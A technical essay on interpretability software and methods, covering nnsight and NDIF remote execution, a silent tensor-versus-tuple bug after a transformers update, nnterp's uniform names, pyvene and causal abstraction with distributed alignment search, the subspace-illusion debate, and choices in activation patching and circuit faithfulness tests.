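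The page for version 0.8.4 still gives the 2024 paper as the one to cite, but that paper describes a mechanism that the library has since dropped. The change shouldn't affect results, since both mechanisms use PyTorch hooks to insert the same values at the same points, but it makes the citation a poor record of how the software worked.

### Experiments on a shared server

Adding `remote=True` to the `with` line sends the experiment to NDIF, which the US National Science Foundation funds. NDIF keeps models loaded on its own hardware and can split one as large as Llama 3.1 405B across many GPUs.

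Anthropic's Garcon also ran models on a server, but it accepted arbitrary code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF could share one copy among users because, in the paper's design, the server checked each operation against a list of permitted ones and gave nobody direct access to the weights. The server presumably has more to check when users can put any Python code in a block.

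Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues justify the service with a survey of 184 interpretability papers. In 2019–2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers. By 2024 the ratio was 10.3. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They suggest that researchers study smaller models partly because large ones are hard to run.

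That is plausible, but researchers also have good reasons to study small models. For instance, a new method is easier to check on a model that others have already examined. The sample also came from one review article's reference list and ended too early to show whether NDIF has changed what people study.

If access is a barrier, a service that removes it for some models will steer research towards those models. A paper may compare three particular large models because NDIF had them loaded. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) was recruiting users for a trial of swapping models in and out, and planned to let users deploy any model from Hugging Face, which would weaken this effect.

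NDIF also determines which version of nnsight its remote users run. In February 2025, it moved its hosted models to nnsight 0.4 and told users to update before running anything remotely. A researcher with a local copy can keep an old version to repeat an experiment, but a remote user can't. This gives NDIF more control over its users' methods than the developers of an ordinary library have.

Remote experiments also have to wait in a queue. Users can bundle several runs into a session and wait only once. This suits experiments planned in advance better than the quick trial and error that Nanda wanted TransformerLens to support.

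Sending results back takes time too. In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream after each of the 126 blocks has 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes each, all of it for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens would come to about 83 gigabytes, while one logit difference per prompt would come to a few kilobytes. In their timing tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues computed the patching measure on the server and returned only that. This is sensible, but computing any other measure then requires a new run.

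### Different names and a silent bug

The three-neuron code works only for models organised like Llama. In GPT-2, the path to the blocks is different and the MLP's last matrix is called `c_proj` instead of `down_proj`, so the code fails with an error message rather than silently. Dumas complains that "you can't just change the name of the model" and expect the rest of the code to work. Anyone who wants to check a GPT-2 result in Llama must first translate the code, which makes the check less likely.

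The form of a layer's output caused more trouble. Hugging Face released version 4.54 of its `transformers` package on 25 July 2025. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) describe an effort to make the code less bloated, which cut the files for standard Llama models to about 500 lines. Dumas reports that from this version on, Llama and Qwen layers returned a tensor instead of a tuple, and that this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". The tensor had previously been the tuple's first item. Most users of Hugging Face's models never look at a single layer's output, so they had no reason to notice the change.

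nnsight passes on whatever the model returns. Its users had therefore learned to write `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple. The same expression is valid for a tensor, but there it selects the first prompt in the batch. For a batch of eight prompts with ten tokens each, in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the results are:

| Code | If the layer returns a tuple | If the layer returns a tensor |
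|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Activations for all eight prompts | Activations for the first prompt |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes the layer's output for all eight | Zeroes it for the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | The last token's vector for each prompt | One coordinate at each of the first prompt's ten positions |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | The last token's vector for each prompt | Error |

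An ablation written as in the second row would leave seven of the eight prompts unchanged. If the true effect were about the same for every prompt, the measured average would be an eighth of its real size, and a researcher could easily conclude that the layer matters little. Testing on a single prompt would not expose the mistake, because the first prompt is then the whole batch. The last two rows meant the same thing under the old version, so an optional colon determined whether a user got a warning.

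Users of TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer` avoided this problem because it implements its own transformer blocks. Leaving the original model intact protects an experiment from copying errors but exposes it to every change Hugging Face makes. On NDIF, the output format depends on the server's version of `transformers`.

The change has since reached GPT-2. According to NDIF's documentation pages, GPT-2's layers return tuples in version 0.6.2 and a plain tensor in 0.8.4, though attention modules still return tuples. Anyone who copies the older page's zeroing example into a current installation will ablate only the first prompt of a batch. Even the maintainers have found tuples confusing. NDIF's guide for AI agents uses `output[0] = hs` in one example and marks the same form as wrong in another.

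### nnterp's names and checks

Dumas released nnterp to give nnsight users one set of module names across models, and published a paper about it in November 2025. The library loads a model through nnsight and applies a renaming table for the model's architecture. For GPT-2, `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and `ln_f` becomes `ln_final`. The standard names are close to Llama's, so Llama needs little renaming beyond moving `model.layers` to `layers`. The original names still work, and users can write their own table for an unsupported model.

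nnterp also has accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which always return a tensor, whether the layer produces a tensor or a tuple. This solves the problem that version 4.54 created. The vector at `layers_output[5]` is TransformerLens's `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, apart from any centring.

The accessors cover the input and output of each block, attention layer and MLP. Adding the attention probabilities gives at most seven places per block, compared with 17 hook points per block in TransformerLens's GPT-2 small. Queries, keys, values, single neurons and the outputs of single attention heads have no standard names. A researcher would have to use each model's original names to patch a head in the IOI circuit or run the three-neuron experiment. Dumas lists access to queries, keys, values and neurons as future work.

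When a model loads, nnterp runs four checks:

1. Each module's output has the expected shape.
2. Attention probabilities sum to 1, if the user has turned them on.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers "preserve[s] causality".

According to Dumas, the checks caught the 4.54 change on the day it was released. They are well suited to catching failures like this, where a module returns the wrong kind of object or an edit has no effect.

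The checks are less suited to catching a name that refers to different quantities in different models. GPT-2 adds the output of its attention module directly to the residual stream, but Gemma 2 normalises it first. `attentions_output` is therefore what attention adds to the stream in GPT-2, but in Gemma 2 it is the output before normalisation. The shapes are the same and edits have an effect in both models, so a comparison between them could go wrong even if every check passed.

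Dumas promises "perfect compatibility" with Hugging Face's implementations on the package's download page, but in the paper describes the checks as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may persist. Access to attention probabilities is the most fragile part, because nnterp finds them by the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, which a new release can change. It also requires a slower way of computing attention. nnterp did not yet support models that encode and decode text in separate parts.

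Dumas reports coverage of 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants in the abstract, and 21 families in a later section. The appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, but attention probabilities did not yet work for four of them.

### Why uniform names returned

nnterp may look like a rejection of nnsight's approach, but nnsight's developers had not argued against uniform names. In a forum post, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, they gave the library's purpose as "remote science on very large neural networks". Different names for different models were a side effect of leaving the models alone. nnsight even has a renaming option, which nnterp uses for its tables.

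The two projects were also close from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Dumas for feedback as an early user of nnsight. By 2026, NDIF listed nnterp among its own tools, and its site hosted nnterp's documentation, including NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*. One user wrote a library to get uniform names and nnsight's developers then adopted it, which is a sign of demand but doesn't show how many users wanted the same thing.

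Most of Dumas's reasons concern convenience, but one concerns evidence. Dumas writes that the field increasingly emphasises validation across models, and shared names make that easier. A claim that holds in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma is better supported than one that holds only in GPT-2. Researchers can accept this argument and still treat the names as a convention.

However, nnterp also has built-in functions for several common methods, so it standardises methodological choices as well as names. Dumas describes these functions as incorporating best practices. For example, to measure how likely the model is to answer "London", nnterp tracks the first token of the word with and without a leading space. Without the space, the first token can be "Lon", which also starts other words.

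Activation steering is another example. It adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The recipe in NDIF's guide adds the vector at the last token only, while nnterp's `steer` function adds it at every token unless the user sets `token_positions`. Neither comes with a reason for the choice. Someone who switches from the recipe to `steer`, perhaps only so that the same code works on Llama, will be running a different experiment.

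## pyvene and the theory of causal abstraction

A team based mainly at Stanford University released pyvene, a library for intervening on neural networks, in 2024. Several of its developers had already helped work out causal abstraction, a formal theory of what such interventions can establish. The theory defines what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Users can run the library without accepting the theory, which has drawn serious objections.

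### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable's value is determined by other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as "the sum of the first two numbers". In either model, a researcher can overwrite a variable and recompute everything that depends on it.

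To compare the two, the researcher proposes an alignment. It assigns a group of activations to each variable of the algorithm, along with a function τ that translates the activations' values into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Slightly simplified, the condition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give is

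τ(*N*[*I* ← *i*](*x*)) = *A*[τ(*I* ← *i*)](τ(*x*)).

Here *N*[*I* ← *i*](*x*) is the state of the network on input *x* after the researcher sets the activations *I* to the values *i*, and the right-hand side is the result of the matching experiment on the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every input and every intervention.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two to get a partial sum *S*₁, stores the third separately, and then adds the stored number to *S*₁. On [1, 3, 5] this algorithm computes *S*₁ = 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6] it computes *S*₁ = 9 and outputs 15. If a researcher runs it on [1, 3, 5] but replaces *S*₁ with the 9 from the other run, the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

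The researcher suspects that a hidden neuron, L₃, plays the role of *S*₁. To test this, they run the network on [1, 3, 5] (the base input) and replace L₃'s value with its value on [4, 5, 6] (the source input). Other hypotheses about L₃ predict different outputs:

| What L₃ contributes to the output | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
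| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis and counts against the other four. If the source were [4, 5, 5], the last two rows would both predict 14, so the test could not distinguish between them. The alternatives that a match can rule out therefore depend on the researcher's choice of inputs.

This operation, called an interchange intervention, is the same as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. In an ordinary patching experiment, the researcher may check only whether the output moved towards the other answer.

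### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention, so researchers report how often they do. For a set *D* of pairs of base input *b* and source input *s*, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (number of pairs in *D* for which *N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)) / (number of pairs in *D*),

where *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's answer on *b* after the patch from *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues define IIA over all possible pairs. A task with 1,000 inputs already has a million of them, so in practice researchers usually take a sample.

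An IIA of 50% means little on a yes-or-no task, because guessing would score the same. IIA also counts only the network's top answer, so a patch that raises the predicted answer's probability from 1% to 45% scores nothing if another answer is still more probable.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable in an algorithm need not correspond to particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two truth values, coded as 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the input vector by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.20. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is 0.08.

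The obvious algorithm stores the two truth values separately. If a researcher copies the value of its first variable from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the algorithm outputs "true". But doing the same with the network's first hidden neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The test seems to show that the network does not implement this algorithm.

If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates equal the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). After the researcher undoes the rotation, the network computes 0.08 and answers "true". In the rotated coordinates, IIA is 100%.

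Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning such a rotation:

1. The researcher chooses a place in the network, a variable in the algorithm, and the number of dimensions *k* that the variable may occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the intervention.
3. The code rotates both activation vectors with a matrix *R*, replaces *k* coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, rotates the result back and finishes the run.
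4. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to make the expected answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With one dimension, the method amounts to finding a direction *v* of length 1, and the patched vector is

*h*(base) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base)) *v*.

In DAS, researchers find *k* by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which learns *k* along with the rotation.

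Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). They tested an algorithm that first computes whether each pair is equal. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. For an algorithm that only remembers the first object, IIA stayed near 50% in every layer. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

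Their second experiment shows that a perfect IIA can be misleading. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% that seemed to represent whether the first word implies the second. But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the network had stored the two words and represented the relation between them only implicitly.

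### Interventions as dictionaries

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, made the intervention the basic unit of the library. The user describes it in a Python dictionary, a list of named settings. One of their examples sets up DAS in GPT-2 with four settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `layer` | 8 | Which block to patch |
| `component` | `block_output` | Where in the block: here, the residual stream after it |
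| `low_rank_dimension` | 1 | The number of dimensions, *k* |
| `intervention_type` | `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` | The operation: here, an efficient form of DAS |

pyvene wraps GPT-2 in an object that applies these settings. The user then calls that object with the base prompt "The capital of Spain is", the source prompt "The capital of Italy is" and the token position to patch. That position is 3, which means "Spain" and "Italy" because counting starts at zero. The user also writes the expected answer, " Rome", into the training code. After many such examples, the library should have learned a direction that carries the country's capital.

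Users can run different experiments by changing the intervention type. `VanillaIntervention` replaces the activation without rotating it, `AdditionIntervention` adds a vector, and `CollectIntervention` saves the activation and changes nothing. Users can also combine interventions. In one example, Wu and colleagues patch from "The language of Spain is" into "The capital of Italy is", and then patch from that altered run into "The capital of Spain is". The model's top five answers then include "Italian".

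Because the settings are data, the library can save them with the model and upload both to Hugging Face. nnsight's intervention graph offered a similar advantage at the time. But in most of the paper's examples, the dictionary contains only the layer, the component and the type of intervention. The prompts, token positions and expected answers are in separate code, so a researcher who downloads only the file can rerun the intervention but can't recompute the IIA.

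Wu and colleagues use a small study of gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to show why intervening on activations is useful. The prompts have the form "John walked because", and the model should continue with "he" or "she". At nearly every layer and position, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) could distinguish male names from female ones with 100% accuracy. DAS reached a high IIA in far fewer places, because it requires that changing the activation also change the pronoun, whereas the probe only needs information about gender to be present.

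### Running the code and accepting the theory

pyvene's first example sets three coordinates of an MLP's output to zero. It involves no algorithm, no alignment and no IIA, and a user of TransformerLens or nnsight could do the same. Even DAS runs without any commitment to causal abstraction. The theory comes in when a researcher concludes from the result that the network implements the algorithm:

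| What the user must supply to run DAS | What the conclusion also requires |
|---|---|
| A layer and a component | The network uses the variable there in normal operation |
| Expected answers for the patched runs | The answers come from the algorithm and differ from those of its rivals |
| A number of dimensions | The network stores the variable in a linear subspace of that size |
| A sample of base and source prompts | The match extends to prompts outside the sample |

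The number of people who use pyvene is poor evidence of how many accept the theory. The theory's supporters might reply that everyone who intervenes on a network is already using it. Geiger and colleagues argue that many other methods, including circuit analysis and causal mediation analysis, are special cases of causal abstraction. The Stanford post describes causal mediation as a test of an algorithm with three variables in a chain: an input, an intermediate variable, and an output. That description may be correct, but a researcher can do a causal mediation experiment without knowing about the description or agreeing with it.

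The library does build in one assumption that matters to the theory: its ready-made DAS interventions use only rotations. Many researchers justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions or flat subspaces. A rotation is enough to line these up with coordinates. Geiger and colleagues also give a practical reason. They write that their definitions would allow any invertible, differentiable map, but that with nonlinear maps "efficient implementation becomes harder".

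### causalab

pyvene leaves the algorithm itself to the user, who can type in the expected answers without ever writing the algorithm down. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, maintains a library called causalab that fills this gap. The README, Goodfire's *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a network and an algorithm as two causal models and implementation as the relation of causal abstraction between them. A causalab user defines the algorithm in code as a set of variables, the values each can take, the links between them, and a function that computes each variable from its parents. The library uses this model to work out what should happen after an intervention, and runs the interventions on the network through pyvene.

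As of March 2026, causalab had five baseline ways of choosing what to patch:

- the whole activation vector
- directions that DAS learns
- a learned mask that selects individual neurons or other features
- principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- features from an existing sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features

A learned mask can also select among the principal components or the autoencoder's features. Goodfire describes the theory as "agnostic" about which of these are the right building blocks. A user can therefore test the same algorithm with several methods and see whether the results agree. The tests would not be fully independent, since pyvene carries out the interventions for all of them.

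Using causalab is closer to using the theory of causal abstraction, because the user has to state an algorithm before the library can test it. This lets other researchers see the hypothesis, but it doesn't make a high interchange intervention accuracy stronger evidence. The indirect object identification task was still in the repository, in a list of outdated tasks.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a subspace can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that receives a number *x* and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

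0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the number to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). Its component along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched vector is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third neuron. The patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and changes the output through the second, although the network never connects the two.

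Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this information in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from zero), a component that Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task. They found another direction in the residual stream after that layer. Their main measure was the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above that the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

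| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions, the disconnected part, have no effect on its output. Removing this part from the MLP direction eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues defined that part as the dimensions that don't affect the name-mover heads' queries, which is only an approximation because other heads also take input from the residual stream.

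They considered the residual-stream result a success for DAS because the direction closely resembled the one that most affects the name-mover heads' attention, and because the S-inhibition heads wrote to it, as the known circuit predicts. They also found that a search could identify a direction in the MLP that strongly affected the model's behaviour even when the MLP's weights were random.

pyvene's developers answered within about two months. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion" and called the cases discoveries about distributed representations. A network's inputs usually cause some variation in directions that later layers ignore, they argued, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part.

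To show this, they applied the test to the third neuron of the toy network, which carries the number. Without its disconnected part, this direction kept only 20% of its effect and the patched output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

The 20% comes from a scaling choice. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and removing the disconnected part leaves a vector of length 0.45. Rescaling this vector to length 1 removes the loss, because the patched vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, which is incorrect. But the illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both candidates reduce to it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of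 its effect and looks better than the correct one. The test therefore fails to separate the correct direction from the illusory one in the toy network, with or without rescaling, which partly supports the reply. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP can affect the output in hundreds of directions.

The two groups also disagreed about which measure to use. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model gets about 92% of the original prompts right. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the search had failed and that no further explanation was needed. They pointed out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of one name from 50.5% to 50.25% reduces the logit difference by about 50%.

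That example is far from the actual experiment, though. The average logit difference on the task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a large change for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so none of them needs to flip the answer alone. IIA is suited to testing whether one place contains the whole variable, and the logit difference to testing whether it contributes.

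Wu and colleagues had a stronger argument about a second experiment, which used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than return the answer from the source prompt and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agreed on a good deal. Both found a usable direction in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70% in one study and 75% in the other, and almost nothing in the MLP by that measure. Geiger, who had signed the reply, also co-authored the critique when it appeared at ICLR 2024. The researchers gave reasons for their methods and checked each other's numbers, which is better evidence of methodological agreement than a shared library would be, even though they never settled on a measure.

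### Maps that fit too much

Another objection concerns the class of maps that a search may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a researcher allows any invertible map instead of only rotations, nearly every network matches every algorithm for its task. Their proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
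2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up what the algorithm would do with that input, then select an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The network matches the algorithm perfectly, but the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

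The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a small invertible neural network. On the IOI task, this reached an IIA of 100% for Pythia language models with random weights. In the one model they followed through training, IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training doesn't always find it. In a small network for the equality task, an algorithm that remembers the first object stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. The search also failed on IOI when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences.

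Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that such variables exist. If they allow every map, though, a match is almost uninformative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise, and suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They are willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match is explanatory. They argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do on new kinds of input. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same way by comparing the two relations, the child should also be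 able to do so with arrows. Similarly, a variable for "the price is between these two numbers" should still work when the prompt changes from dollars to lira.

The failure on unseen names supports this reply, because a test on new names would have exposed the bad map. But the nonlinear maps generalised to new test sentences with familiar names. Whether a map passes therefore depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs, and neither the definition of IIA nor pyvene's dictionary specifies that.

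Restricting the search to linear maps is not a complete defence either. Geiger and colleagues had already run DAS on randomly initialised networks in 2023. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose as the hidden layer became much larger than the input, because the larger layer contained more random structure that the search could exploit.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more specific failure, in which a search joins two unrelated directions in a language model into a single feature. For example, if one direction records whether a noun is masculine or feminine and the other controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, gender can appear to control the verb through the joined feature.

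In an invented example, "the man" has activations (−2, 1) and "the woman" has (2, 1), where the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents number, with positive values for singular. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which is plural, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The reverse patch gives (0, 3), which is singular, so the verb is "is". Both results match an algorithm in which women take plural verbs. An IIA computed only on pairs of a man and a woman would therefore be 100%, even though the unpatched model contradicts that algorithm by using "is" after both nouns.

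This resembles the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, except that the model really uses the second direction, so there is no dormant part for their test to detect. Sutter and colleagues report finding such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

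### An audit of unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that these disputes follow a pattern in which researchers make a causal claim without stating its assumptions, and someone else later finds a case where one of them fails. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, a term from econometrics for the conditions under which data can establish a cause. They list two for causal abstraction: the correspondence between network and algorithm must survive intervention, and the search must find real alignments instead of statistical artefacts. A high IIA doesn't show that the second holds, because a spurious alignment can also produce one.

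They audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. In five papers, the researchers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the further assumptions this required, and in three more they partly did so. Only in the other two did the researchers clearly distinguish the score from the causal claim. Both were critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues. The DAS and Boundless DAS papers were among the six that discussed identification assumptions in part.

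Lin and Liu chose the small sample by hand, and one person coded it. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, who again found no dedicated section, but this adds little because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

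A paper without a section on its assumptions may still give reasons for them. Geiger and colleagues had no numbered list of assumptions, but they ran DAS on random networks, which bears directly on whether the search can produce artefacts. Lin and Liu give them partial credit for this kind of testing. Lin and Liu's proposed rules for conference papers would require researchers to name each assumption, say why it is plausible, and either test it or state what would count against it. Researchers reporting a DAS result would then have to defend the choice of a linear map, which a pyvene user can now make by naming an intervention type.

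## What patching code leaves to the user

In pyvene, users name the intervention they want. TransformerLens' patching module sets most of the intervention in code, but users supply the metric, the function that turns the model's output into a score. They often copy the metric from a tutorial. Since 2023, several groups have tried to justify a common choice of metric.

### The patching module

The module's source code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), consists of one general function and a set of helpers built on it. For the John and Mary prompts, a call to one helper might look like this:

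```python
def metric(logits):
    return logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]

scores = get_act_patch_resid_pre(
    model, corrupted_tokens, clean_cache, metric)
```

Here `mary` and `john` are the names' indices in the vocabulary, and `clean_cache` holds the activations from the clean run. The helper runs the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrites the residual stream entering one block at one token position with its clean value, and stores the score that `metric` returns. It repeats this for every block and position. In GPT-2 small, a 15-token prompt takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs and produces a table of 180 scores.

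Other helpers patch the outputs of attention layers, MLPs and single heads, or a head's queries, keys, values and attention pattern. Each helper fixes the hook point and whether to patch positions separately or all together. All of them insert clean activations into the corrupted run. TransformerLens' documentation page, *transformer lens.patching*, justifies this by saying that if moving one activation corrects a wrong answer, "we can be confident that the activation moved was important". The code doesn't check which prompt is which, so a user can patch in the opposite direction by passing the clean prompt as `corrupted_tokens` and the corrupted activations as `clean_cache`, although the argument names don't make this option obvious.

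The metric has no default, and the documentation's only suggestions are "loss, logit diff, etc". The function doesn't rescale scores, so users who want a scale from 0 to 1 have to write the rescaling themselves. They also decide how to average over prompts, because `metric` must return one number for the whole batch. The function keeps that number and discards the logits, so anyone who later wants a different metric has to repeat all 180 runs.

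Another patching library, graphpatch, similarly leaves the measure to the user. The example in its *What is activation patching?* also inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, then passes the outputs to an evaluation function that the user writes. By contrast, *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library with a built-in measure for reward models, which score how good a response is. A reward model outputs a single number, so the obvious measure is the change in that number, whereas a language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and somebody has to decide which logits matter. The reward-lens library also offers both directions of patching as named modes.

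Users often take their metric from a tutorial. In TransformerLens' main demo notebook, Nanda measures patching by the logit difference between "John" and "Mary", so anyone who adapts the example starts with that metric. Later papers present this setup as the standard form of the technique. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes activation patching as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and defines its effect as the change in logit difference. Since the library has no default metric, the many users who chose this one must have copied an example, followed a recommendation or worked out the reasons for themselves.

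### Six choices in an ablation

A sweep of single patches suggests which components matter. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate many components at once and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that such a test involves, apart from the metric:

| Choice | Options | TransformerLens' helpers | Original test of the IOI circuit |
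|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Residual stream, layers, heads or parts of heads | Heads |
| Component | Node, edge or whole path | Node | Node |
| Replacement value | Another input's activation, an average, zero or noise | The clean prompt's activation | An average |
| Token positions | All or only some | One at a time or all | Specific to each head |
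| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Repair | Damage |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it | The component under test | Everything outside the circuit |

A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one. Patching a node changes what every later component receives, while patching an edge changes only what one later component receives from that node.

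The direction of patching and the set of components patched together determine what a test can show. If a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores clean activations inside the circuit, the clean signal can travel from the circuit's heads along connections that aren't in the circuit, so an incomplete circuit may still pass. If the researcher instead runs the clean prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, the clean signal can travel only through the circuit.

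Miller and colleagues classified seven well-known papers by these choices, including the IOI paper and studies of gender bias, factual recall and Python documentation. No two used the same combination. Three repaired a corrupted run, as TransformerLens' helpers do, and four damaged a clean one. Some of this variety is reasonable, because researchers looking for the layers that store a fact don't need to isolate a complete circuit. But it also means that circuits with similar scores in two of these papers may differ greatly in quality.

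### Retesting the IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues then tested published circuits under different choices. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit, meaning that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. They measured this by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences that have the same form but use three unrelated names, with none repeated, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

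Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially.
- Using an activation from one of the three-name sentences (resampling) instead of an average lowered them. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of leaving the circuit's own positions alone, also lowered them.
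- Averaging over more three-name sentences steadily raised them.

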